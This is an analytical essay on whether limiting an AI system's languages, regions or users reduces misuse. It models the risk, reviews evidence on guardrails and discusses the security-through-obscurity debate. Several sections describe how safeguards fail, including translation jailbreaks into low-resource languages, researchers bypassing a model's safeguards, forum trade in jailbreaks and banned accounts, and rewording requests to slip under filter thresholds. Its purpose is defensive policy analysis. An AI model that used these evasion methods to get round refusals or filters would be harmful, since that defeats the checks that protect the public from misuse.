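# Does limiting an AI system's language, region or audience reduce misuse?

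## What these limits are and how they could affect misuse

Access limits restrict which languages an AI system supports, which countries it serves, who can use it or how many people know where to find it. Several large AI developers use them and give safety as one of their reasons. The reasoning is that if fewer people can reach a system, fewer can use it to write malware, run scams or plan an attack. These limits have drawbacks whether or not they reduce misuse. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that blocking a country may prevent misuse from there but also denies the benefits to everyone else in that country, and that checking who is eligible requires collecting personal data.

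Many specialists think wider access brings more misuse. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Brammer (2023) consulted people from AI companies, universities and think tanks and set out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The paper concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with each step towards openness, though this rests partly on the group's collective judgement because data were scarce. The levels mostly describe how much of a model a developer makes available, so they leave open whether limiting access by language or country reduces misuse, and by how much.

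### Four kinds of limit

The mildest limit is a list of supported languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 supported eight (English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai), while the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 supported more than 70, according to the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues. On its own, such a list only shows users which languages the developer vouches for. People can still type in another language, and the model may well answer, because it learns languages from web text in the first stage of its training. To block other languages, a developer has to add a barrier such as a language allow-list, which is a filter that accepts text only if it recognises a permitted language.

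In a regional block, the developer refuses service to users from certain countries. It can identify them by network address, phone number, payment method or, for companies, ownership. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turns away companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, RTÉ reported in September 2025.

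In a restricted release, the developer or a government chooses who can use the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a recent example, in which the company released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

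The remaining limit is an unannounced or hidden address. Suppose a company runs a test chatbot at a web address that it has never published, with no login. Anyone who finds the address can use the system, so the only protection is that people don't find it. Solaiman and colleagues mention a similar case, in which organisations vary a system's visibility on a hosting platform, for instance so that only staff see it. But a platform that enforces such a setting checks who is requesting access, which a hidden address does not do, so this case is a small restricted release.

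All of these limits depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that use restrictions on such models are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore, and that the developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so its language list restrains only those who choose to follow it.

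### How a chatbot refuses, and how refusals fail

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write from enormous amounts of text. Some of what it learns is dangerous, so developers use safety training to teach it to refuse or deflect harmful requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *Second Key Update* that these ratings can be inconsistent, skewed or incomplete. Developers also devise their own attacks and train the model to resist them, but attackers routinely come up with new ones.

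A guardrail filter is a separate program that screens what goes into or comes out of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses two filters. One rejects harmful requests before the model sees them, and the other checks the request and answer together and blocks the answer if it is harmful. Developers can choose how strict their filters are. Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5 to block many cybersecurity requests that it knew were probably innocent, because stricter filters let fewer harmful requests through.

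Account monitoring comes on top of both. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in serious cases a staff member reports the person to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to come back under a new name. Unlike the filters, account monitoring requires the developer to know something about who the user is.

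Defence in depth means using several imperfect protections so that an attacker must pass all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against a disease, and lists user vetting and staged release among the measures a developer can take. Access limits are therefore one more layer, outside the others. Layers help most when they fail on different requests, but in some languages they may fail together. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and report that developers and researchers designed most safety methods and tests for English and a few other well-documented languages. If a model's safety training and its filter were both based mainly on English data, a request in Zulu might get past both for the same reason.

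A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. The jailbreak most relevant to language limits is the translation attack, which puts a harmful request into another language. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the attacker translates an English request into a language where refusals are weaker, then translates the answer back. The attacker does not need to know that language.

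Such attacks typically use a low-resource language, one with little text available for training. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. This share has little to do with how many people speak a language. Bengali is in the lowest group although it has, by the paper's figure, 285 million native speakers.

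Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate depends on which requests the testers chose, who or what judges the answers, and how many tries count as one attack. For example, if a request works one time in ten and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two studies of the same model and attack could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% just because one counts a single try as an attack and the other counts ten.

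A high compliance rate does not necessarily mean a high risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) reports that, for one method of misusing models in cyberattacks, leading models complied with about 90% of requests and gave useful answers to about half. It still rates the present risk as modest, because the method speeds up techniques that attackers already have and helps only people with the skill to use them. It judges that an openly available tool of the same kind would be considerably more dangerous, because more people could access it.

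### Counting the harm

Those considerations fit into one piece of accounting. Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use an AI system to do damage:

*misuse risk = the sum, over groups of would-be misusers, of (attempts that reach the system) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (extra harm that a success makes possible beyond other available means)*

An attempt succeeds, in this sense, when the system gives the help that the person was after.

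Clymer and colleagues work out a more detailed version for a single group, novices acting alone with less than $30,000. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* the damage from each attempt that ends in real harm. People differ in how much time *t* they will put in, with a distribution *f(t)*, and *p(t)* is the chance of causing the harm after that much time. The risk is then

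*R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

They calculate *R* twice, once with the protected AI assistant available and once with no assistant, and attribute only the difference to the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues model a safeguard as lost time, which is a useful way to think about access limits too. Suppose a novice could put 40 requests to an unprotected assistant in 10 days, and getting round the protections takes another 20 days. The chance of success they would have had on day 10 now arrives on day 30, and some people will have given up by then. So a barrier can lower risk without being impassable, provided that enough would-be misusers run out of patience. How much it lowers risk depends on the size of the delay compared with the effort people already expect to make. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. A regional block that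 takes an afternoon to get round will hardly stop someone that determined, though it might stop an impulsive scammer.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine cyberattack scenarios using four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above a baseline with little or no AI. No single quantity accounted for the rise across the scenarios. Such estimates are rough, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. But the pattern matters for access limits because reducing the number of attempts does not prevent growth in the damage each one can do.

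The last factor, extra harm, is the easiest to forget. Kapoor and colleagues call it marginal risk in their study of open-weight models, meaning the harm that a model adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They looked at research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies did not clearly measure it. Anthropic's published draft scale for rating jailbreaks shows why the comparison matters. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

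Something similar happened in practice in 2026, when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. By that account, the bypass gave the researchers almost nothing they couldn't have gotten elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reaching such a finding about its own product, but the reasoning is sound and also applies to access limits. If an attacker can get equal help elsewhere, keeping him out of one system prevents very little harm.

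Regional blocks, restricted releases and hidden addresses all aim to reduce the number of attempts that reach the system. A restricted release might also reduce the extra harm per success, if the chosen users repair weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools. Language limits could reduce the number of attempts, because people who write only in an unsupported language can't use the system. Solaiman and colleagues add that some languages are more common in places with fewer resources for monitoring. Language limits could also lower the chance of success by blocking translation attacks, if the system rejects text in the languages where its refusals are weakest. This requires a filter, because an unenforced list of supported languages leaves that weakness in place.

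The sum runs over groups because a limit rarely affects all of them equally. In an invented example, casual misusers make 1,000 attempts, of which 1% succeed, and each success does one unit of extra harm, for a total of 10. Skilled misusers make 10 attempts, of which half succeed, and each success does 100 units, for a total of 500. A limit that stops 90% of the casual attempts and 10% of the skilled ones cuts attempts by 89%, from 1,010 to 109. Expected extra harm falls by only about 12%, from 510 to 451, so a developer who counted only blocked attempts would overestimate how much the limit helped.

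### Harm that nobody intends

A chatbot can also harm people when no one is misusing it. Deng and colleagues distinguish unintentional cases, where someone writing in their own language encounters a gap in the safety training, from intentional ones, where an attacker looks for such gaps. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an unintentional case in Hausa, a West African language, where a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

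A developer who has not tested a system in Hausa has a decent reason not to offer it in Hausa, even if doing so has no effect on attackers. This protects ordinary users, which is a separate benefit from reducing misuse. The distinction matters when reading the evidence because the same weakness in a language can both harm ordinary users and enable misuse, but the remedies differ. A plain warning or an honest list of supported languages may protect an ordinary user but will not slow down an attacker.

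### Limits with other purposes

Developers also restrict access for reasons unrelated, or only partly related, to misuse. A short list of supported languages may reflect where a company expects customers. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks. It also mentions military and intelligence uses, and the worry that companies in blocked countries could train competing models on Claude's answers. The existence of a limit is therefore poor evidence that the developer believes it stops misuse, and even weaker evidence that it does.

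Sometimes a government imposes the limit. On June 12, 2026, after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, both inside the United States and abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

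## The case for limiting languages, regions and users

People who defend access limits as a safety measure make four arguments: a developer should not offer what it has not tested, small obstacles deter casual misusers, a request is easier to judge when the developer knows who sent it, and a delay gives defenders time to prepare. The arguments overlap in the part of the expected harm they aim to reduce, but each depends on different facts, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

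### Not offering what nobody has tested

The clearest statement of this argument is in Meta's model cards, the documents it publishes about its models. The card for Llama 3, released in April 2024, listed "Use in languages other than English" as out of scope, in the same paragraph as illegal use. Developers could still fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) for other languages if they followed the licence and the acceptable use policy.

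Three months later, the card for Llama 3.1 listed eight supported languages and excluded "Use in languages beyond those explicitly referenced as supported in this model card". In a note to that clause, Meta acknowledged that it had trained the model on "a broader collection of languages than the 8 supported languages". NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, a page that carries Meta's card for Llama 4, lists 12 supported languages and 200 languages in the first stage of training. Llama 3 was also trained on more languages than its card suggested. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, its training data was mostly English with some text in other languages, in which Meta expected the model to perform less well.

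Meta supports far fewer languages than its models have learned, and it gives safety as one reason. According to the Llama 3.1 model card, the model may produce text in languages that don't meet Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. Meta strongly discourages developers from offering conversation in those languages without fine-tuning and added controls. Developers who use the model in those languages are responsible for doing so safely.

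The case for limiting languages rests on the good principle that whoever wants to add a language should first show that it is safe. Clymer and colleagues' example of a safety argument depends on test requests that are representative of what users will ask. A developer that has tested eight languages can't honestly make that argument for a ninth, however well the model seems to write it.

The argument for limiting languages is that it lowers the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds. This requires refusals to be weaker in unsupported languages, as researchers have found, and something to stop people from using those languages, which Meta's version lacks.

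A clause in an open-weight model's licence assigns responsibility but doesn't block any use. Meta confirms that it can't see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model unless the user shares them. The licence lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks it, but Meta has to learn of the breach first. Even the sample instructions in the Llama 4 card name the 12 languages and then tell the model to answer in whatever language the user writes.

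Llama's clause about languages may still do some good indirectly. A company that builds a public chatbot on Llama has a reputation to protect and perhaps a legal department, so the clause gives it a reason to test a new language or filter it out. The clause is unlikely to deter someone who wants help with malware, because he has already decided to break the acceptable use policy.

Meta has since dropped the exclusion from at least one model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for an open-weight model released in August 2026, says the model was trained on more than 100 languages and doesn't mention language among the out-of-scope uses. It says only that Meta has not evaluated every language and that developers should test the ones they plan to use. The change makes no difference to misusers, since the old wording didn't stop them either.

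### Friction for casual misusers

Friction is any small amount of time, money or trouble it takes someone who wants to do harm to get help with it. Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, argues for friction by analogy. Handguns and fentanyl are available worldwide, but grocery stores don't sell them, because some people have destructive impulses that pass if acting on them takes effort. Miessler accepts that some AI models will help with anything, but he doesn't want them to be the norm for billions of people.

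Miessler is defending refusals, but the same mechanism applies to access limits, since finding a foreign phone number or filling in an application form also takes effort. He also wants everyone on Earth to have the best AI, which is hard to reconcile with blocking whole countries.

Friction reduces the number of attempts, and how far it does so depends on people's patience. Suppose, for illustration, that the time people will spend follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. The share who give up at a barrier that takes time *d* is then

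*share who give up = 1 − e^(−d/m)*

If getting past the barrier takes an hour, 63% of people in a group whose patience averages one hour give up, compared with only 1% in a group whose patience averages 100 hours. The case for limits therefore depends on casual misusers being numerous and doing enough harm that deterring them matters.

The first point has decent support. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* says the number of potential attackers grew once people with little skill could use hacking tools written by others, and argues that AI is now increasing that number dramatically. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* likewise predicts that inexperienced opportunists will favour tools that require little expertise, though it found in early 2025 that few attackers had adopted AI.

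The best evidence that friction works comes from cybercrime forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, and analysed about 3,200 of them by hand. Forum users had some early success with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 frustration was widespread because working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some users moved to open-weight models, where old jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model, but these models were slower and generally much less useful. Hughes and colleagues call this compelling evidence that guardrails make it harder for novices to use AI for cybercrime at scale.

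*Generative Propaganda* (2025) studied AI-made political content in two settings, one of them Taiwan. It similarly found that guardrails visibly affected what casual participants produced but did not hold back people with more technical skill.

Both studies concern refusals and filters, so they support access limits only by extension. The forum study also gives reason to doubt that friction prevents much harm. Low-skilled users found little use for AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts, so many of the people whom friction turns away might have achieved little anyway. Hughes and colleagues caution that people who use AI effectively may have less reason to post about it, so some users may achieve more than the forums show. They also observed an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and requests for help with evading bans, so users can pay someone else a small amount to deal with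 the friction.

The finding about weak open-weight models may also soon be out of date. Meta reports that Muse Glimmer solves 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that a compressed version with about 1% lower accuracy across 15 benchmarks fits on a consumer graphics card. Obstacles at the big online services prevent less misuse when frustrated users can switch to a model that capable.

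### Knowing who is asking

Many requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. The owner of a piece of code and someone planning a break-in might use the same words to ask for its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company was starting to give users some cybersecurity capabilities based on identity and trust. Restrictions that ignored who was asking had hindered honest security work.

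Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, develops the idea into a general scheme. The dilemma in the title is that a system which sees only the text must either refuse some legitimate users or help some attackers. Users can supply context in the chat, for instance by claiming to be vaccine researchers, but an attacker can type the same sentence. Attackers can also split a harmful project into a series of ordinary technical questions, each of which looks fine by itself. An identity document, an employer's confirmation or a government certificate is harder to invent, so the proposal makes access depend on these:

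1. With the help of specialists, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. It breaks broad topics into components and judges how often each one serves harmless or harmful purposes.
2. The developer decides what proof a user needs for each category. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and some knowledge about viruses requires a biosafety certificate.
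3. Users who want a restricted category complete the verification, and the developer records which permissions they have.
4. While the model is writing an answer, the system classifies the output to see whether it belongs to a restricted category.
5. The system compares the category with the user's permissions. If the user lacks the right one, it refuses and says which verification is missing. If the classification is uncertain, it can let the model finish, keep a more detailed log and review the answer before sending it.

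An earlier version of Wybitul's paper suggested starting with only two tiers. Most uses would need no verification, while advanced biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would require proof of affiliation with an institution. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone, whatever their credentials.

Classifying the output is the hard part, and Wybitul considers three ways to do it. One is to train a separate model for each level of permission. This is very robust, because a model can't output what it never learned, but it might require dozens of models. Another is to run a guardrail filter over the output, which is practical today. Such filters are sometimes less capable than the model they check, because they have to be fast, and attackers can exploit the difference.

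The most ambitious option is to concentrate each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own small module inside the model. When the model activated its virology module, for example, the system would check the user's permissions. An attacker who kept the module from activating would lose access to the knowledge in it. When Wybitul proposed this design, nobody had tested it or the other two designs for sorting outputs into risk categories.

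To estimate the inconvenience of verification, Wybitul searched the topic labels of a million anonymised conversations with Claude for words associated with pathogen biology. Matching conversations made up 0.85% of the total, so even a crude system that required verification for all of them would leave more than 99% of use unaffected. For comparison, one existing set of filters wrongly refused about 0.5% of requests. But nearly all of the extra checks would fall on people who work in or study biology. Wybitul also acknowledges that linking real names to requests creates a surveillance risk, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could be shut out.

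The scheme reduces misuse only if the developer requires credentials for some answers that the system now gives to anyone. This would also stop an attacker who asks for a project piece by piece. Requiring credentials only where the system now refuses everyone would make it more useful to legitimate users without making it safer.

Used like that, the scheme lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. It might also reduce the number of attempts, because verified users leave a record. *Generative Propaganda* gives some reason to expect this. It found that legal fears and concern for their reputation restrained people with a lasting online identity, but not those who could switch identities. Identity checks make switching harder.

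All of this assumes that credentials are a reasonable guide to intentions and that attackers can't easily forge, steal or borrow them. But a qualified virologist can have bad intentions, and an attacker can steal an honest virologist's password. The assumption seems plausible for a biosafety certificate but much weaker for an identity check that costs less than $2, by Wybitul's figure.

The argument also gives little support to limits by language or country. If Wybitul's scheme works, it works because it gathers facts about a particular person. Two people in the same city who write in the same language may want a model for opposite purposes, but a regional block treats them alike.

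### Time for defenders

The last argument is that a limit can help even though it won't work for long. OpenAI expected that many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available from different providers, so keeping its own model from attackers could help only temporarily. It planned to give defenders the most capable models first, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable.

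Part of the benefit is that attackers go without the tool for a while, but the more lasting part comes from the repairs. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures of this kind lower the damage a successful attack does, or the chance that an attack succeeds, rather than making a model's safeguards harder to evade. A repaired flaw stays closed even to an attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model, so this benefit can outlast the limit that made it possible.

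The benefit of giving defenders early access depends on how quickly they work. Suppose a new model can find a certain set of software flaws, and defenders get access three months before attackers do. If defenders repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, 0.9³, or about 73%, are still open after three months, so they have repaired about 27%. If they repair none, attackers still find the whole set, but three months later.

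The argument therefore holds only if the chosen users can fix flaws and everyone else installs the fixes. OpenAI tried to help with the first condition by committing $10 million in usage credits and inviting applications from teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Attackers must also lack an equally good model until the fixes are installed, and the restricted releases from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Mythos give some idea of how long attackers go without one.

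Of the limits developers use, restricted release fits this argument best because it gives the model to particular defenders. A regional block could give defenders time only if most attackers were in the blocked countries and did not get around the block. It would also keep the model from defenders in those countries, who may be running the same vulnerable software as everyone else.

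## The objection that this is security through obscurity, and the reply

Computer security specialists have a standard objection to protections of this kind. They call them security through obscurity, meaning that they rely on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it is. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that this objection soon came up in the debate about AI misuse. The team behind Grover, a model designed to write fake news articles, published its work partly because it considered security through obscurity ineffective.

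The objection was originally to hiding a system's design, but most access limits restrict who can use a system without hiding anything. Whether the objection applies depends on the limit and on why specialists came to distrust secrecy.

### Secrets that too many people share

Distrust of security through obscurity goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. Only the key, a short secret the correspondents share, has to stay hidden. The third requirement was that they must be able to memorise the key and change it whenever they like.

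Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of codebooks, tables and machines. The French army of his day used a code dictionary. If many officers carried copies, the enemy might capture one in any battle they fought, even if every officer was loyal. The army therefore had to restrict ciphers to its most senior commanders, which made the ciphers much less useful. Kerckhoffs also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

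A secret is much harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. The secret then has a 95% chance of surviving the year if five people know it, but only a 0.7% chance if 500 do.

It also matters how hard the secret is to replace. Officers who lose a key can agree on a new one, but an army that loses its codebook has to print another and get it to everyone. Petitcolas (2023) concludes in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget the need for easy replacement. Kerckhoffs considered it essential but didn't expect too much of it, because an army can't count on changing its keys at will during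 a long campaign.

Princeton CITP's blog post *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys in different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. And if they generate keys at random, they can calculate how much work guessing one would take, whereas nobody can predict how long an attacker will take to work out a design.

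In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon made Kerckhoffs's principle a starting assumption of his theory of ciphers, writing in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that "the enemy knows the system being used". He admitted that this was pessimistic but thought it realistic in the long run, because the enemy would probably find out.

Shannon also showed how to account for an enemy who doesn't yet know the system. If the sender might be using any of three types of cipher, the choice of type is part of the key, though usually a small part. If each type has a similar number of keys, trying all three takes roughly three times as much work as trying one. By comparison, a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys.

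Kerckhoffs also responded to some officers who held that a cipher only had to resist for three or four hours, since a wartime order soon loses its importance. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy had broken one message, they could immediately read all the others in the same key.

The second reply weakens the argument that friction deters casual misusers, because that argument relies on the assumption that each person has to overcome the obstacle alone. If a group's patience averages one hour and an obstacle takes ten hours to work out, then by the friction formula given earlier, more than 99.99% of the group give up. If someone then posts a method that takes five minutes to follow, only 8% give up. An obstacle may therefore work very well until someone shares a solution that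 others can copy, and then deter very few people.

### Weaknesses that nobody repairs

Secrecy can also make the system worse. *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002), a draft for the body that develops internet standards, argued that hiding a weakness makes people less likely to repair it and more likely to exploit it. Hackers gain status by revealing weaknesses to each other, so the knowledge spreads quickly. If security professionals keep quiet, most defenders may be the last to know. Bellovin and Bush thought such secrecy had probably delayed cryptographic protection for the internet's domain name system.

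They endorsed the custom of giving a product's maker a short, reasonable warning about a weakness before publishing it, so that the maker could prepare a repair.

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson gives an example of how suddenly an obscure system can fail. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years. Some of the manuals were available online, but few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them, so the lack of published attacks showed only that hardly anyone was looking. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, which left the technology largely ineffective.

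Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this experience to AI. They stress that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone has found, so hiding a flawed system leaves it open to the next person who looks. They also report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage research into their weaknesses. Their main subject is openness about how AI systems work, but the point that hiding a flaw does not repair it also applies to limits on access.

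Suppose a developer learns that its model refuses fewer harmful requests in Zulu and responds by dropping Zulu from the list of supported languages. The model still has the weakness, and the developer has less reason to fix it. A regional block could have a similar effect by shutting out researchers in the blocked country who would have reported problems. Neither effect is inevitable, since a developer can keep testing unsupported languages and give outside researchers special access, but a developer who considers the limit a solution may not do so.

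### Obscurity as one layer

Few specialists think obscurity is worthless. Hall and colleagues call the idea that hiding a system helps protect it "in a technical sense correct". If two systems are equally well protected but one has a secret design, an attacker has to do extra work to understand that one. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it is risky and can create a false sense of security.

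A post at CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, defends obscurity more strongly. Its author, who accepts some of the blame for popularising the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the 1990s, argues that secrecy provides some security because it makes attackers do more work.

A leaked secret does less damage when it was one layer of protection rather than the only one. Suppose a hidden web address keeps out half of all attackers, and a login keeps out 99% of those who find the address. One attacker in 200 gets in, or one in 100 if the address leaks. With no login, the same leak raises the share who get in from half to all. A false sense of security can also do harm. If a developer trusted the hidden address enough to accept a login that stops only 90%, one attacker in ten would get in after the leak.

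How much extra work obscurity creates for attackers depends on how they operate. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to reconcile the computer specialists' slogan with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". Explaining part of his answer on the Full Disclosure mailing list, he argued that secrecy is most likely to help against a first or unique attack. It helps less when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they find.

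By that standard, secrecy is poor protection for an online chatbot. A user can send it hundreds of requests, see at once which ones it refuses, and post the results. Secrecy is much better suited to protecting a troopship. According to the Princeton post, a navy has to keep the route secret because it can't encrypt a ship and beam it across the ocean. The enemy may get only one chance to intercept the ship, and the secret loses its value when the ship arrives.

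Publishing details can also harm an AI system directly. Hall and colleagues observe that people can game a system once they know which measure it uses to make decisions. The researchers know of no good parallel in computer security. A guardrail filter might have this problem if its developer published the exact score at which it blocks a request, since attackers could reword their requests until they scored just below it. Keeping that score private is reasonable, provided the filter remains useful if someone works it out.

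*Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (Schneier, 2002) separates two questions that the slogan "security through obscurity" tends to merge. The first is whether a system would stay secure if its details became public, as Kerckhoffs's principle says a good design should. The second is whether to publish those details. Publication is worthwhile when outsiders are able and willing to check the design, and others on the same side can learn from it. Schneier thought ciphers met both conditions, but missile guidance failed the second because enemies would benefit and hardly anyone else would. A developer can therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing everything about how it screens its users.

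### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

Even as an extra layer, obscurity is useful only if it hinders attackers more than defenders. Anderson proved in 2002 that, under the standard assumptions of software reliability theory, it hinders both equally. He set out the argument in a conference paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and later developed it in the paper that describes the bank processors.

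Testers tend to find the easiest faults first, so a large system becomes more reliable only slowly. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test reveals a security fault is roughly

*E ≈ K / t*

where *K* depends on how good the software was to begin with. Now suppose the developer hides the source code, the readable version of the program, and this makes each fault λ times harder to find. An attacker's next test is λ times less likely to succeed. But if the defenders also had to work without the source code, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/λ hours with it, so more faults remain:

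*E ≈ (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t*

The two effects cancel out, so the attacker's chance doesn't change. The proof assumes there are many independent faults, that people find them at random and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson knew real systems depart from these assumptions. He meant the result to draw attention to the departures, because they determine whether openness or secrecy is better in a particular case.

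One departure is that some defenders may have better access than attackers. A small extension of Anderson's formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose insiders test for *t₁* hours with the source code and outsiders test for *t₂* hours without it. An attacker who lacks the source code then has a chance of about

*E ≈ K / (λt₁ + t₂)*

compared with *K* / (*t₁* + *t₂*) if everyone has it. With λ = 5, 1,000 insider hours and 10,000 outsider hours, secrecy cuts the attacker's chance by 27%. With 100,000 outsider hours, it cuts it by only 4%, because the outsiders' testing swamps the insiders' advantage. And if the 10,000-hour outsiders give up testing altogether because of the secrecy, the attacker's chance is more than twice what it would be with full openness.

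For an AI system, the faults might be jailbreaks, and the outsiders might be independent researchers. A restricted release gives the developer and its chosen testers an advantage over attackers, but the developer loses the work of everyone else. Restriction therefore improves the safeguards only if the chosen testers are numerous or good enough to make up for that loss.

Anderson discusses another departure that seems particularly relevant to chatbots, which accept an almost unlimited variety of requests. A system might have a million faults, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the same one, so repairing faults one by one barely improves such a system. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's argument that publishing the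 faults might even do net harm, because everyone who hasn't installed the latest repair becomes an easy target.

Shevlane and Dafoe challenge the assumption that faults get fixed immediately. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and can distribute it automatically over the internet, and the patch usually removes the problem completely. Many kinds of AI misuse exploit human habits instead. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can patch.

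Software that detects AI-made content doesn't necessarily solve this. A company that wanted to catch faked voices might have to monitor its calls, pay for a lot of computing and accept false alarms about genuine callers. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. When the Grover team used its own detector to screen out the most easily recognised articles, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them.

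In a preliminary analysis, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm. They expect publication to be most useful to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Access limits probably affect a similar middle group most, because the least skilled attackers can do little with a model and the most skilled have other options.

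Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is stronger for some kinds of AI misuse than for others. When a jailbreak works on a model that the developer runs on its own computers, the developer can fix it for all users at once. Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually lasted a week or less, which suggests that this happens quickly. Such weaknesses are therefore quite like software flaws, and the usual case for telling the developer and then publishing seems to hold. It is much harder to protect everyone from a convincing imitation of a relative's voice. The argument thus supports restricting who can use a dangerous ability more than it supports hiding the faults in a model's safeguards.

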